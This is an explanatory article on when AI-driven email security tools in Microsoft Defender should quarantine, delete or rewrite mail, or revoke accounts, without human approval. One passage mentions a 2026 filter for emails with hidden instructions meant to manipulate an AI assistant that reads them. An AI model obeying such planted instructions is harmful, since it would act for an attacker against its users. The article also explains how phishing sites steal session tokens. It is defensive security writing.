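# Automated remediation of email threats: when AI security tools should act without human review

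## What happens to a suspect email, and who decides

In automated remediation of email threats, software acts against a suspect message or account based on its own verdict, before any person has agreed to the action. Companies have screened incoming mail with software for decades, but more recent tools can also remove delivered messages that people have already read, or sign a user out of an account that looks compromised. Microsoft's *Remediate malicious email delivered in Office 365* defines remediation as taking a prescribed action against a threat, which either the system or a security team can do. People disagree about how much of this work should move from the team to the system.

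Microsoft Defender for Office 365, the security service Microsoft sells for the mailboxes it hosts, is a convenient example because Microsoft documents each step. The service's approval rules have changed since 2024.

### One message, from filter to removal

Suppose an attacker has broken into a mailbox at a paper supplier and uses it to email forty people at one of the supplier's customers. The email has the subject line "Overdue invoice" and links to a fake Microsoft sign-in page that sends any password entered there to the attacker. This is phishing, in which a message poses as something trustworthy so that the reader gives up a password, opens a harmful file or otherwise lets the attacker in.

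If the attacker had left out the link and asked the accounts department to pay future invoices into a new bank account, the email would have been business email compromise. In this fraud, the attacker impersonates a colleague or trading partner, or writes from their real account, to obtain money or data. A filter has less to examine in these emails because they may contain no link or file. In November 2024, Microsoft added filters for this fraud that use large language models to analyse an email's wording and infer what the sender wants.

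Before an email reaches anyone, a filter examines its sender, text, links and any attachments, then gives a verdict of malicious, suspicious or harmless. A tool may attach a confidence to a malicious verdict, which is the tool's estimate of the probability that the verdict is correct. If these estimates are accurate, about 95 in every 100 malicious verdicts with a confidence of 0.95 should be right. Microsoft uses confidence bands, with "phishing" and "high confidence phishing" as separate verdicts that have separate consequences.

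In the example, the filter finds nothing, because the attacker has left the linked page blank and will add the fake sign-in form only after the email has arrived, so all forty copies get through. A malicious message that a tool classifies as harmless is a missed attack, or false negative. A false positive would occur if the filter blocked a genuine reminder from the supplier about money owed.

Checking continues after delivery, in a stage Microsoft calls zero-hour auto purge (ZAP). As Microsoft updates its threat signatures, ZAP rechecks mail from the last 48 hours and acts on messages whose verdict has changed. By early afternoon, say, Microsoft has learned that the link in 25 of the forty copies is dangerous and has reclassified those copies as high confidence phishing. ZAP moves them into quarantine, a holding area outside the mailbox, whether or not anyone has read them. Recipients aren't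 notified, and by default only administrators can see or release the messages. If the verdict were ordinary phishing, ZAP would follow the organisation's policy, and Microsoft's default policy would send the messages to the Junk folder.

The other 15 copies carry a different link and stay where they are. One of their recipients finds the message odd and presses the Report button in Outlook. The report triggers automated investigation and response (AIR), a feature of Defender's Plan 2. Other triggers listed by Microsoft include a ZAP removal, a user's click on a suspect link and strange behaviour in a mailbox, and an analyst can also start an investigation by hand. In Microsoft's example of a reported message, the investigation checks who sent it and from what infrastructure, whether other copies got through, and whether it fits a known campaign.

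The investigation also searches the organisation's mail for similar messages and groups them into clusters. A cluster can contain every message with a file or link that the investigation has found to be malicious. According to Jeffrey Appel's guide to the feature for administrators, messages can also be grouped more loosely if they have the same subject or body-text fingerprint and came from the same domain or IP address.

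If enough messages in a cluster already have a threat verdict, the tool gives the whole cluster that verdict. Microsoft doesn't say how many is enough. The tool then applies the verdict to the message that started the investigation, even if it found nothing wrong with that message on its own. The reasoning is that attackers vary their messages to get past filters, and an analyst investigating by hand would draw the same inference from the other messages in the cluster.

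In the example, a search on subject and sending domain returns 46 messages. Forty are from the attacker, and six are real payment reminders that the supplier's staff sent that week with the same subject line and domain. Of the 46, 25 already count as high confidence phishing, so suppose the cluster passes the test. AIR then proposes to remove the 21 messages still in mailboxes, of which 15 are malicious and six are the supplier's real reminders. The removal is a soft deletion, which hides a message but keeps a recoverable copy for a set period. Microsoft acknowledges that a cluster's query can be too broad and include unrelated email. Its remedy is for an analyst to open the query and narrow it, which helps most if done before the deletion.

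### Where a person can stand

When prior approval is required, the tool queues the deletion of those 21 messages until someone on the security team with the right permission chooses Approve or Reject. Microsoft recommends deciding as soon as possible. While the action waits, AIR periodically repeats its searches and cancels the action if the messages are no longer in the mailboxes. Meanwhile, recipients can still open the 15 dangerous copies.

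With later review, the tool deletes all 21 emails immediately, and a person then checks them and restores the six that should have stayed. Defender has a history page where administrators can filter for removals "decided by" automation and move messages back to the inbox, provided the recoverable copies still exist.

The remaining possibility is no review, where the organisation learns of a mistake only if somebody complains. The software may be the same as under later review, but if the organisation assigns nobody to read the history page, it has no review.

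Filters that act before delivery have long worked without human review, with little controversy. Holding every suspect message for human review would halt email delivery. Microsoft has continued to add to these filters, and in July 2026 it introduced one, on by default, for emails with hidden instructions meant to manipulate an AI assistant that reads them. The filter automatically quarantines high-confidence cases (Microsoft, 2026).

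Wrongly blocking an email before delivery may be no less harmful than removing it afterward, since the intended recipient of a blocked invoice may never learn that it existed. The dispute over automated action concerns delivered mail for other reasons. Someone may already be working from a delivered message, and a single removal can affect hundreds of mailboxes. Waiting for human review is also a realistic option after delivery, because mail keeps flowing while an analyst decides. The same problem is more serious with accounts, where a wrong decision can stop a person from working at all.

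Automatic action does not always stop at delivery, because ZAP removes delivered mail by default without anyone's approval. ZAP acts on a message because of a verdict on that message, while AIR may propose removing a message because of the other messages it resembles.

A tool can also act alone when it judges an email harmless. AIR automatically closes an investigation when it finds no threat, which Microsoft says is common with messages that users report. If the verdict is wrong, the tool has dismissed an attack that an employee had already reported. Microsoft's *New Built-in Alert Tuning Rules optimize your incident and alert queues* announced twelve rules that reduce informational and low-severity email alerts and leave some of them to AIR. The rules apply from 5 February 2026 unless a customer opts out. A suppressed alert comes back if AIR detects malicious or suspicious activity, so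 this approach depends on AIR's verdict being right.

### Microsoft's defaults, 2024 to 2026

According to Microsoft's 2024 documentation, automated investigations in Defender for Office 365 took no remediation action without approval from the organisation's security team. Microsoft already planned to loosen this rule. Handsontek (2023), which republishes Microsoft's notices to administrators, carried a November 2023 roadmap entry for automatic soft deletion of file and link clusters, with a target date of June 2024.

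The feature came out nearly a year later. Crider (2025), in *Auto-Remediation of Malicious Messages in Automated Investigation and Response (AIR) is GA*, announced for Microsoft on 29 May 2025 that customers could now have AIR carry out its own recommendations "at machine speed". Customers had to turn the feature on. According to Microsoft's *Automated remediation in Automated investigation and response (AIR)*, an administrator can do so for clusters that share a malicious file, clusters that share a malicious link, or both. Soft deletion is the only action available, and clusters of more than 10,000 messages still wait for approval.

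In December 2025 Microsoft added a third box, for clusters with several similar attributes. Handsontek's *Microsoft Defender for Office 365* reproduces the notice, which describes the change as an extension of the earlier one and stresses that it is off by default. Microsoft (2025) has since marked it as launched on its public roadmap. The change is bigger than the notice suggests, because a message in a similarity cluster may contain nothing malicious. Every message in a file or link cluster contains the object that AIR has judged malicious, so the main risk there is a wrong verdict on that object. The supplier's six real reminders do not contain the attacker's links, so they would be safe under the first two boxes but would be removed under the third.

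The notice's introduction also says that AIR will approve all the pending actions it generates, but the details cover only similarity clusters. AIR can recommend other actions, such as turning off the forwarding of a user's mail to an outside address, and the automation settings have no checkbox for that.

Approval was still the default in the autumn of 2026. In a notice updated on 28 August, Microsoft (2026) withdrew the separate AIR tool for laptops and other devices and moved its work into antivirus software that acts automatically, but said that AIR in Defender for Office 365 was unchanged. Releasebot's *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Microsoft's release notes, lists twelve changes between April and October 2026, none of which affects the approval default.

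Microsoft's general overview of AIR was still out of date in May 2026, when it stated that no remediation happens automatically. Automatic remediation is off by default, but an organisation can turn it on, so anyone judging what a tool did in a particular case needs to see that organisation's settings.

It is also easy to credit a removal to the wrong mechanism. A reader of Appel's guide asked why messages were landing in quarantine when the automation was off, and Appel replied that the mechanism was the same. Microsoft's documentation suggests that ZAP was responsible, because ZAP quarantines mail without any opt-in, whereas AIR's automation only soft-deletes it. Microsoft (2026) scheduled ZAP's extension to the Deleted Items folder for June and July 2026, again on by default, so automatic action is expanding even though AIR's approval rule has not changed.

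Other vendors market autonomy more prominently. In Help Net Security's *Keepnet launches AI incident response agents that redefine post-delivery email threat containment* (2026), Keepnet describes agents that take emails reported by employees, apply the customer's policy and confidence thresholds, consider the role and department of the people involved, and then remove malicious messages across the whole organisation, under what Keepnet calls human oversight. Help Net Security's *Barracuda introduces AI-powered email security with automated threat response* (2026) describes a product that removes threats continuously and autonomously, with an assistant that explains each decision so that staff can review or reverse it. As described, Barracuda's product acts before staff review the decision, while the timing of review in Keepnet's depends on where the customer sets the thresholds. Both articles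 cover launch announcements, which show what the companies offer but not how often the agents are right.

### The arguments on each side

The arguments for letting a tool act alone are speed and volume. Approving a removal three hours after delivery is too late to protect someone who entered a password after ten minutes. Barracuda says that its red team, staff who imitate attackers, recreated an attack in which one phishing email led within minutes to a stolen identity, a bypass of multifactor authentication and a compromised computer. Barracuda staged the test and sells the remedy. The test shows that such a pace is possible, but not how common it is. On volume, Crider argues that approving each removal takes time that analysts could spend elsewhere. In 2020, Microsoft found that more than 60% of the cases its internal security team handled from employees' reports were benign. The figure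 is old, and it supports automatically closing harmless reports more directly than automatically deleting mail. But real attacks wait longer in the approval queue when analysts spend hours on newsletters.

Requiring approval can prevent mistaken removals and make a person accountable for the decision. When a tool acts on a cluster, one mistaken judgement removes many messages, and the people affected may not notice that anything has gone. An analyst who opened the example cluster could have seen six messages with no suspicious link, from a supplier the company owes money to, and could have asked someone in accounts. The features a tool compares often don't include that kind of knowledge, which matters most when the verdict depends on wording and inferred intent, as with business email compromise. Since October 2026, Defender's event log has also had a field for the person who approved a removal.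 When AIR acts alone, the log records the decision as automated, and the closest there is to a responsible person is the administrator who ticked the box allowing it, perhaps months earlier and without having seen any of the messages.

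## Holding, deleting or rewriting a message, and undoing it

An organisation can tolerate more mistakes from a tool if its staff can easily reverse them. In the paper supplier example, losing every copy of the six genuine payment reminders would be much more serious than having them sit in the junk folder for a morning. Anyone deciding whether a tool may act alone therefore needs to know which action it will take and how long staff will have to reverse it.

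The table lists the actions from mildest to most severe, as they work in Exchange Online, the hosted mail service that Defender protects. The deletion periods come from Microsoft's *Recoverable Items folder in Exchange Online*, and the quarantine periods come from o365info's administrator guide, *Configure Microsoft 365 quarantine retention period to 30 days*. The junk folder example comes from the University of Delaware's *Exchange Online*, which describes the university's own settings. Other organisations may use different periods.

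| Action | What the recipient sees | Who can reverse it | For how long | What reversal cannot restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning banner | The message in the inbox, with a warning | The recipient can ignore the warning, but text inserted into the message stays there | No limit | A reply or payment that the recipient held back |
| Move to junk | Nothing in the inbox; the message is in the Junk Email folder | The recipient or an administrator | Until something empties the folder (30 days at the University of Delaware) | The time when nobody read the message |
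| Quarantine | Nothing in the mailbox, and a notice only if an administrator has set one up | An administrator; the recipient only where policy allows | For spam, 15 days by default and 30 at most; other periods vary with the reason | A deadline that passed before release |
| Soft deletion | The message is gone from its folder, but Outlook can still recover it | The recipient or an administrator | 14 days by default, 30 at most | Work that stopped while the message was missing |
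| Hard deletion (Microsoft's term) | No copy that the recipient can reach | An administrator only | Whatever remains of the same 14 to 30 days | The same losses, and the recipient's chance to fix the mistake alone |
| Permanent deletion | Nothing | Nobody | No time at all | The message, and perhaps the proof that it arrived |

### From a warning to a deletion

A warning banner leaves the decision to the reader. The tool can insert a line of text at the top of the message, or the mail program can display a warning beside it. The program can remove its warning if the verdict changes, but inserted text stays in that copy and gets quoted in replies. A banner protects only the people who heed it. It can also do harm, because a clerk who sees a warning on a genuine payment reminder may delay the payment.

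Recipients can still get to mail in their junk folder, but they have to think to look there. Security staff can use Microsoft's Take action command to move a message back to the inbox, or to delete a missed attack they find in someone's junk folder.

An organisation's quarantine policy determines what recipients can do with a quarantined message. Microsoft explains that the policy can give them different rights depending on why the tool held the message. For malware and high confidence phishing, Microsoft lets recipients request a release at most, even if the policy would otherwise let them release mail themselves. An administrator can release a message to one or all of its original recipients.

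According to Microsoft, one setting in the anti-spam policy controls how long Exchange Online quarantines both spam and messages caught by its anti-phishing protection. When that period ends, the service permanently deletes the messages, so a quarantine that nobody checks only delays deletion. The default is 15 days, and o365info advises administrators to raise it to the maximum of 30.

In a soft deletion, Exchange Online moves the message to the mailbox's hidden Recoverable Items folder. The recipient can usually retrieve it with Outlook's Recover Deleted Items feature. That helps someone who has lost a real invoice, if they know it existed. But a recipient convinced that a phishing email is genuine can retrieve that too, so soft deletion is less reliable than quarantine at keeping a dangerous message from a determined reader.

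The 14-day default also limits how late a review can still undo a deletion. If AIR soft-deletes the supplier's six reminders on 1 October, Exchange Online by default removes the recoverable copies on 15 October. If the supplier waits a month before calling about its money, even the 30-day maximum may be too short. A security team that reads Defender's history page once a month will be unable to reverse many of the removals listed there.

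Microsoft warns that recovering a message depends on each mailbox's retention settings and on whether Defender still holds the data about the message, so one automated removal across forty mailboxes may be reversible in some and final in others. The Recoverable Items folder also has a size limit. Microsoft's *Change how long permanently deleted items are kept* notes that a litigation hold, which preserves a mailbox's contents for a legal dispute, overrides the time limit on keeping deleted items. An administrator should check these settings before turning on automatic deletion, because the defaults may not apply to the mailboxes that matter most.

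Microsoft uses "permanently deleted" in two senses, which can mislead. The "permanently deleted items" in that title stay in the Recoverable Items folder for 14 days, so they are soft-deleted. Microsoft's *Recover deleted messages in a user's mailbox in Exchange Online* uses the same phrase for items that someone has purged from that folder. Users can't recover purged items, but administrators can until the retention period ends, if a feature called single item recovery is on. Microsoft's *Restore deleted data in Exchange Online* lists this feature as on by default. A log entry that reads "hard deleted" or "permanently deleted" therefore doesn't prove that the message is gone, and an administrator who sees one should look for a copy straight away.

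### Restoring the message and restoring the situation

The table's "for how long" column covers only the message. A released email can still arrive after the deadline it announced, when the recipient may already have lost a discount or a contract. Removing a message that someone has already read can interrupt their work. For example, a buyer following a supplier's delivery instructions might find them missing halfway through the job. The history page offers the inbox and the junk folder as destinations for a restored message, so an email that the buyer had filed in a project folder may not return there.

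A missing email can cost a party its chance to appeal, as a Florida case shows. On 18 March 2014 a trial court ordered the Emerald Coast Utilities Authority to pay the other side's legal fees in a case about the compulsory purchase of land. The court clerk emailed the order to the authority's lawyers, Odom & Barlow, at 7:28 p.m. on 20 March, but the authority said they received no copy until the time for an appeal had run out. On 12 May it asked the trial court to cancel the order and reissue it, which would have given it more time to appeal. The trial court refused, and the Florida District Court of Appeal upheld the refusal in *Emerald Coast Utilities Authority v. Bear Marcus Pointe, LLC* (2017).

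Odom & Barlow ran its own Microsoft Exchange server with a built-in spam filter. In 2011, about two months after the firm installed the server, someone set the filter to delete suspected spam permanently without telling the recipient. William Hankins, the firm's computer consultant, advised against this because the filter was very unreliable and could delete real mail. He recommended paying an outside company to filter the mail, but Richard Barlow, a partner, refused because of the cost. The server was set not to keep email logs, to save disk space, and the firm had no backups. In 2015, after the missed appeal, Hankins proposed an online backup for roughly $700 to $1,200 a year, and the firm rejected that too.

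Because of these settings, nobody could establish what had happened to the order. The clerk's logs showed that the firm's server had accepted the email without an error. Hankins thought the filter might then have deleted it. Another expert examined the server and five workstations and found neither the emails nor any sign that someone had destroyed them. ABA Journal's *Law firm's automatic deletion of spam emails is blamed for failure* reported that the system had apparently taken the order for spam and erased it. That is likely, but the witnesses did not prove it. The article describes an opinion of 10 August 2017, which the court withdrew and replaced on 6 October.

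Florida's rules let a court set aside an order because of "excusable neglect", which can include clerical errors and system failures. The appeal court held that the trial judge could reasonably find that the firm had done something worse by making a "conscious decision to use a defective email system" without safeguards in order to save money. It also counted other failings against the firm. Opposing counsel's paralegal checked the court's website every three weeks, and the same routine would have alerted Odom & Barlow in time. Barlow had also refused to join in asking the court why its order was taking so long. The judgment therefore doesn't establish that the filter setting alone would have lost the case. Lawyers Mutual of Kentucky's *Failure to Risk Manage Spam Email Costs Firm Opportunity to Appeal* puts the fees at up to $1,000,000, a figure that does not appear in the judgment.

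A less strict filter setting might not have saved the appeal either. The court cited *Onwuchekwe v. Okeke* (2010), in which a federal appeals court considered a claim that email settings had diverted a court notice. The appeals court held that the lower court had not abused its discretion by concluding that sending court messages to the spam folder was inexcusable neglect. Quarantine or the junk folder would have given Odom & Barlow an easy chance to recover the email before the deadline, along with evidence of what its server had received. But the firm would still have needed someone to check those messages, or a second source, such as the court's website, to show that an email was missing.

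### How a tool rewrites a message

A tool can also leave the message in place and change its contents, most commonly the links. Microsoft Defender does this with a feature called Safe Links.

Before delivery, Safe Links scans the links in an incoming message and replaces each one with an address that leads to a Microsoft server. With the recommended settings, Microsoft holds the message until the scan has finished. When the reader clicks a link, Safe Links checks the original address against a list of known malicious ones. The server shows a warning page if the address is on the list and otherwise sends the reader on to the site. Safe Links also tests addresses with no established reputation by "detonating" them, which means opening them in an isolated environment to see what they do. Microsoft runs these tests in the background, so an early reader may reach a new malicious page before the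 test has finished. A separate setting, which Microsoft recommends, scans suspicious links and links to files when the reader clicks them.

Checking a link again at the click helps because the page can change after delivery, as the attacker's did in the paper supplier example. A check at two in the afternoon could find the fake sign-in form that wasn't there at delivery. It would also block the attacker's link without affecting the supplier's six real reminders, which don't contain it. Rewriting can therefore stop most of the danger from a phishing email with a known bad link, and it does much less harm to legitimate email than deleting a similarity cluster. Rewriting does nothing about an email that merely asks the accounts department to change a bank account number.

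An organisation can keep the check without rewriting the links. In this mode, supported versions of Outlook check an address with Safe Links when the reader clicks on it. Other mail programs don't. Microsoft gives the example of a user who opens his mail in one of them and is phished when he clicks a link to a page that the attacker made malicious after delivery.

Attachments present a similar choice. A tool can remove a suspicious file and deliver the rest of the message with a note in its place, or it can rebuild the file, which vendors call content disarm and reconstruction. To rebuild a file, the tool copies the text, images and layout into a new document of the same type and leaves out anything that can run, such as macros (small programs inside a document). The reader gets a usable file straight away, but a spreadsheet that needs its macros will stop working, and a digital signature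 on a PDF will no longer match the rebuilt file. Staff can reverse either step only if the tool has kept the original.

Even holding a file for a scan can go wrong. Hiroshima University's *M365 Service Status* (2025), which reproduces Microsoft's notices, recorded a fault on 28 April 2025 in which attachment scans got stuck, so users might not receive their attachments. The tool had not yet judged whether those files were malicious.

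The third kind of change is inserted text, such as the warning banners described above. It's the crudest, because the tool adds words to a message that someone else wrote. The sender's HTML, the code that controls how an email looks, surrounds the warning, so an attacker can try to use it to hide the warning.

### What rewriting costs

Rewriting makes it harder to see where a link leads. Security training often tells staff to inspect an address before clicking, but a rewritten link begins with Microsoft's name whatever its destination. Outlook displays the original address when the reader hovers over the link, though readers may still see the rewritten address in a mail program that lacks this feature or when they paste the link elsewhere. George Mason University advises users who see a Safe Links warning page to read the site name in the browser bar closely, and to contact support if they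 think the block is a mistake. Microsoft says attackers often use copies of its default warning pages and suggests that customers add their own branding.

Links also stay rewritten when an employee manually forwards a message, even to a recipient outside the organisation. A customer or lawyer who has never bought Defender may then depend on a Microsoft server and its verdict to open a link. If the organisation uses another security product that wraps links first, Safe Links may be unable to check the original addresses.

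Rewriting a message also breaks signatures that show whether anyone has altered it. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sender's mail server calculates a signature from the message body and some of its headers, and other servers check it against a key that the sender's domain publishes. If a tool changes one link or adds one line of warning, the signature no longer matches the text. This seldom matters on first delivery, because the recipient's mail service can check the signature before the tool changes anything. But if the altered message goes on to another organisation, the signature check fails there, and that organisation's filter may treat a genuine email as a forgery. The broken signature also makes it harder for an investigator to prove later what the sender wrote. When a mailbox forwards mail automatically, Safe Links leaves the links alone unless the final recipient also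 has Safe Links or the links were already rewritten in an earlier message.

With S/MIME (Secure/Multipurpose Internet Mail Extensions), the sender signs a message with a personal certificate and the recipient's mail program checks the signature. Any change in transit invalidates the signature, so the program warns the recipient about a genuine message. Microsoft avoids this by having Safe Links skip S/MIME-signed messages. Links in those messages get no Safe Links protection, although Microsoft's ordinary spam and malware filters still apply. An attacker who obtains a certificate, or breaks into the mailbox of someone who has one, would benefit from the same exemption.

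Scanning can also use up links that work only once. Many websites send a link that signs the user in, resets a password or confirms an address, and cancel it after the first visit. If a scanner opens the link first, the website may count that as the visit, and the user will then find that the link has expired. Usually they can ask for another, but that doesn't help if the sign-up has closed. Websites can reduce the problem by having the link open a page with a confirmation button, which a scanner that only loads the page won't press.

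Administrators sometimes see link visits that nobody in the organisation seems to have made. In *Microsoft clicks appearing in UrlClickEvents*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Kotowska (2025) asked about clicks in Defender's log that came from Microsoft's own internet addresses and apparently not from a user. The question concerned a malicious link and doesn't show that a scanner had used up a one-time link. It suggests that organisations should be wary of treating every logged click as a person's decision, especially if a click can trigger an investigation or action against the user's account.

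### The day Safe Links blocked Google

Every rewritten link depends on a verdict at the time of the click, so one wrong verdict can disable links in old and new messages at once. This happened on 2 September 2026, when Safe Links began to treat ordinary Google Search links as malicious. Users who clicked them saw the warning "Opening this website might not be safe". In a service alert seen by BleepingComputer, Microsoft blamed an inaccurate security classification. Administrators also received alerts about the supposed threat in the Defender portal and in Sentinel, Microsoft's security monitoring product.

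Mynavi News' *Microsoft DefenderがGoogle検索リンクを誤ってブロックする不具合* (2026) reported that the warnings appeared when people moved from Google's results to other websites. TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware* reported that the affected links were in emails and Teams messages, which fits better with what Safe Links checks. According to TechSpot, the incident lasted about seven and a half hours and ended at 10:17 UTC on 2 September. But BleepingComputer reported that Microsoft first acknowledged the fault at 10:30 UTC that day, while it was still investigating, so at least one of these times is probably wrong. By early 3 September, Microsoft had declared the issue resolved, though some effects lingered while the correction spread. It did not disclose how many customers were affected, but it classed the incident as an advisory, a label it typically uses for problems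 of limited scope.

Copying a blocked link and pasting it into a browser didn't help. Channel 24's *Вбудований антивірус від Microsoft почав блокувати посилання на Google* explains that Safe Links had already replaced the address. The user had copied the long address of Microsoft's server, so any browser connected to that server, which looked up the same wrong verdict and displayed the same warning. Typing the original Google address by hand or running the search again would have avoided the server.

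This explanation holds for email but not for Teams, although Channel 24 applies it to both. According to Microsoft's documentation, Safe Links doesn't rewrite links in Teams and checks them only when a user clicks. A link copied from a Teams chat should therefore have been the real Google address, and it should have opened in a browser. BleepingComputer's account of the service alert doesn't distinguish between email and Teams.

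Customers could do little about the block themselves. Microsoft recommends turning off the option that lets users continue past a warning page. This protects them from real threats but also prevents them from getting past a mistaken warning. An administrator can list addresses that Safe Links should not rewrite, but Safe Links may still block them when a user clicks on them. The stronger remedy is to report the address to Microsoft as clean and add it to a separate list of allowed addresses. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether Safe Links rewrites addresses on this second list. Allowing every Google address would be risky, because attackers can route victims through Google's own redirects.

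The block was easy to reverse. Once Microsoft had corrected the classification, the existing links could work again, and nobody had to restore any messages. None of the reports mentions deleted mail, but deletion would have been much harder to undo. If AIR had acted on the Google verdict in an organisation that lets it delete link clusters automatically, staff would have had to find the affected clusters and move the messages back before each mailbox's retention period ran out. BleepingComputer lists several other recent faults in which Microsoft's filters misjudged legitimate mail, including one in February 2026 that quarantined messages, so a tool's owner should expect to need a way to undo such errors.

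## Revoking a user's access

Removing an email or blocking its link protects only the people who have not yet acted on it. Suppose, in the paper supplier example, an accounts clerk opened the email at noon and typed her password into the fake sign-in page. ZAP may quarantine her copy an hour later, but the attacker still has the password and can read her mail or write to customers in her name. To stop this, the tool or an administrator has to act on her account, and the strongest actions also interrupt her work.

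Many organisations require multifactor authentication, in which the user gives a second proof of identity, such as a code or an approval on a phone. A stolen password alone then isn't enough to sign in, but some phishing sites can get past the second check.

### How a phishing site steals a session

In an adversary-in-the-middle attack, a fake site passes what the user types to the real service and shows the user the service's responses, including the request for a second proof of identity, such as a code. When the user completes the sign-in, the service issues a session token, a piece of data that keeps a browser or program signed in. The token passes through the attacker's site, so the attacker can copy it and use it from another computer. The service doesn't ask for a code again, because the sign-in already included one.

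Microsoft observed a campaign of this kind between 14 and 16 April 2026 that targeted more than 35,000 users in over 13,000 organisations. The emails posed as notices of a code of conduct review. A link in the attached PDF led through two CAPTCHAs to a page where readers had to sign in to schedule a discussion of their "case". Microsoft thinks the first CAPTCHA was probably meant to obstruct automated analysis. The figures include everyone targeted, whether or not they signed in.

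Most attacks on cloud accounts are simpler. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), a white paper from the German security company ERNW, reports that about 97% still rely on passwords, for example by guessing them. Multifactor authentication defeats many of these attempts, so token theft is becoming more important. Passkeys, which replace the password with a cryptographic key on the user's device, resist the relay because they work only at the genuine web address.

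Entra ID, Microsoft's service for accounts and sign-ins, issues access tokens and refresh tokens. An access token gives access to a particular service, such as a mailbox, and lasts an hour by default. A refresh token obtains new access tokens and lasts 90 days in most programs. Using a refresh token also produces a new one, but Microsoft doesn't cancel the old one when this happens, so a thief with a refresh token could stay in an account for months. Browsers often hold a cookie that does a similar job.

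Changing the password ends some of these sessions and leaves others running, as this condensed version of Microsoft's own table shows.

| Action | Sessions begun with a password | Browser sessions begun without one | App tokens obtained without one | Tokens held by apps on their own servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User changes or resets the password | End | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| Administrator resets it in the Azure portal | End | Continue | Continue | Continue |
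| Administrator resets it in the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin centre | End | Continue | End | End |
| User or administrator revokes all refresh tokens | End | End | End | End |

If the clerk typed her password into a relay, changing it should end the stolen session. But if she signed in without a password, by approving a prompt on her phone, a stolen browser session would survive any of the password resets in the table. The responder may not know which kind of session the attacker holds, so it is safer to revoke all her sessions as well as change the password.

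### From a forced sign-in to a suspended account

Session revocation cancels the session cookies in the user's browser and every refresh token issued to their applications. Entra ID does this by resetting a date on the account and refusing tokens issued before it. According to Microsoft, the user must then sign in again, on every device, to all the applications they had allowed.

Revoking a user's access doesn't always take effect immediately. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, warns that revocation does not cancel access tokens, which work until they expire. This overstates the delay for Microsoft's main services, which support continuous access evaluation. Entra ID notifies the service that a user's access has changed, and the service refuses a token that would otherwise still work. Microsoft aims for a near-immediate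 response but allows for delays of up to 15 minutes.

In laboratory tests, ERNW found that SharePoint and Teams enforced a revocation within about 10 to 30 seconds. Exchange, which holds the mail, typically took around five minutes, long enough for an attacker to send a fraudulent payment request. Only 33 of the 740 Microsoft services that ERNW could analyse supported the feature. Applications from other companies can be even slower, because many issue their own session cookie after the user signs in, and Microsoft says Entra ID can't directly revoke those cookies.

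After a revocation, the user can regain access by signing in, but so can an attacker who has the password and can pass the second check again, perhaps by tricking the user once more.

A forced password reset makes the stolen password useless. For services that support continuous access evaluation, it takes effect about as fast as a revocation. The user is locked out until they choose a new password, which may take a few minutes with self-service reset but much longer through a help desk. For organisations that also run Active Directory, the older directory that Microsoft customers host themselves, Microsoft recommends resetting a compromised account's password twice. Otherwise, an attacker may be able to use a stored form of the old password while the change spreads between servers.

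Defender can start the reset itself. Microsoft's training page *Automate, investigate, and remediate* describes an investigation of an account that was sending malicious mail, in which Defender blocked the link, deleted related emails, and triggered a password reset and multifactor authentication for the user. AIR normally waits for approval, so the example doesn't reflect Defender's default behavior.

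Neither revocation nor a reset undoes changes the attacker made while inside. A rule that forwards the clerk's mail to an outside address can keep working after the attacker loses the session. Turning the rule off protects later mail without locking anyone out. If the rule was genuine, perhaps because the clerk was sending invoices to an outside bookkeeper, someone can turn it back on and forward the missed messages by hand. Microsoft's training page lists turning off forwarding among the actions that wait for approval, along with removing delegation, which lets one person open another's mailbox. Wrongly turning off a forwarding rule usually does less harm than wrongly suspending a user, so an organisation that automates suspensions but requires approval to turn off forwarding rules should have a reason for doing so.

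An attacker may also have registered their own phone as a sign-in method, and could use it to pass the next security check or reset the new password. Removing the method prevents this but may leave current sessions running, so the tool also needs to revoke those sessions. Removal locks out the user only if the phone was theirs and they had no other method, for example because they replaced their handset that morning. The help desk then needs to confirm their identity and register the phone again.

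In consent phishing, the victim allows a malicious application to read their mail rather than giving away a password. The application then holds its own tokens, and those stored on its own server still work after the user changes their password, as the table shows. Revoking refresh tokens ends that access for now, but the user's permission remains on record, so the application could regain access if the user signs in to it again. Withdrawing consent removes the permission, although an access token already issued may work for its remaining minutes. The user keeps their account and loses only the application, which they can allow again if the organisation's rules permit it. Mistakenly blocking an application for everyone could halt a scheduling or accounting tool that the whole company uses.

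Suspending the account stops the user, and anyone posing as them, from getting new tokens for any application tied to Entra ID. This gives staff time to find out what the attacker changed. In guidance revised in June, Microsoft (2026) tells administrators to clear the "Account enabled" setting and then select "Revoke sessions". Existing access ends about as quickly as it does after a revocation, though applications with their own cookies may allow access for longer.

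Only an administrator can re-enable a suspended account, and the change takes time to reach other services. After a brief suspension, Microsoft gives a typical delay of 15 minutes for SharePoint and Teams and 35 to 40 minutes for Exchange. A mistaken suspension can therefore leave the user without email for more than half an hour, even if someone notices the mistake at once.

Wrongly forcing a user to sign in again is far less disruptive than wrongly suspending her account. If the clerk has her password and phone to hand, signing in might take her two minutes. After a wrongful suspension, she has to find out what happened without email or Teams, reach an administrator and wait for a decision. If that takes two hours and Exchange needs another 40 minutes, she loses 160 minutes of email. On those assumed figures, one wrongful suspension takes up as much time as 80 unnecessary sign-ins, so a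 tool should need much stronger evidence to suspend an account than to force a sign-in.

When an account looks risky but is not certainly compromised, Entra ID can require a phishing-resistant sign-in and a new password before the user continues, instead of blocking the account. According to ERNW, Microsoft recommends letting users clear the risk themselves because a block can shut out legitimate users and disrupt operations. An attacker with only a stolen token or password should fail that check, while the real user passes it without waiting for an administrator.

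### Automatic attack disruption

A Microsoft Defender feature called automatic attack disruption already suspends accounts without prior approval. It tries to stop an attacker who is active in the organisation's systems, whereas AIR deals mainly with messages.

The feature combines evidence from email, devices, accounts and cloud applications into a single incident, identifies the accounts and devices that the attacker controls, and acts on them. In the clerk's case, the evidence might be a click on a known phishing link, a sign-in from an unfamiliar place and a new forwarding rule. Each could be innocent by itself, but if the clerk were travelling, that would explain only the sign-in. Microsoft says it uses several kinds of machine learning to judge such combinations, including small language models.

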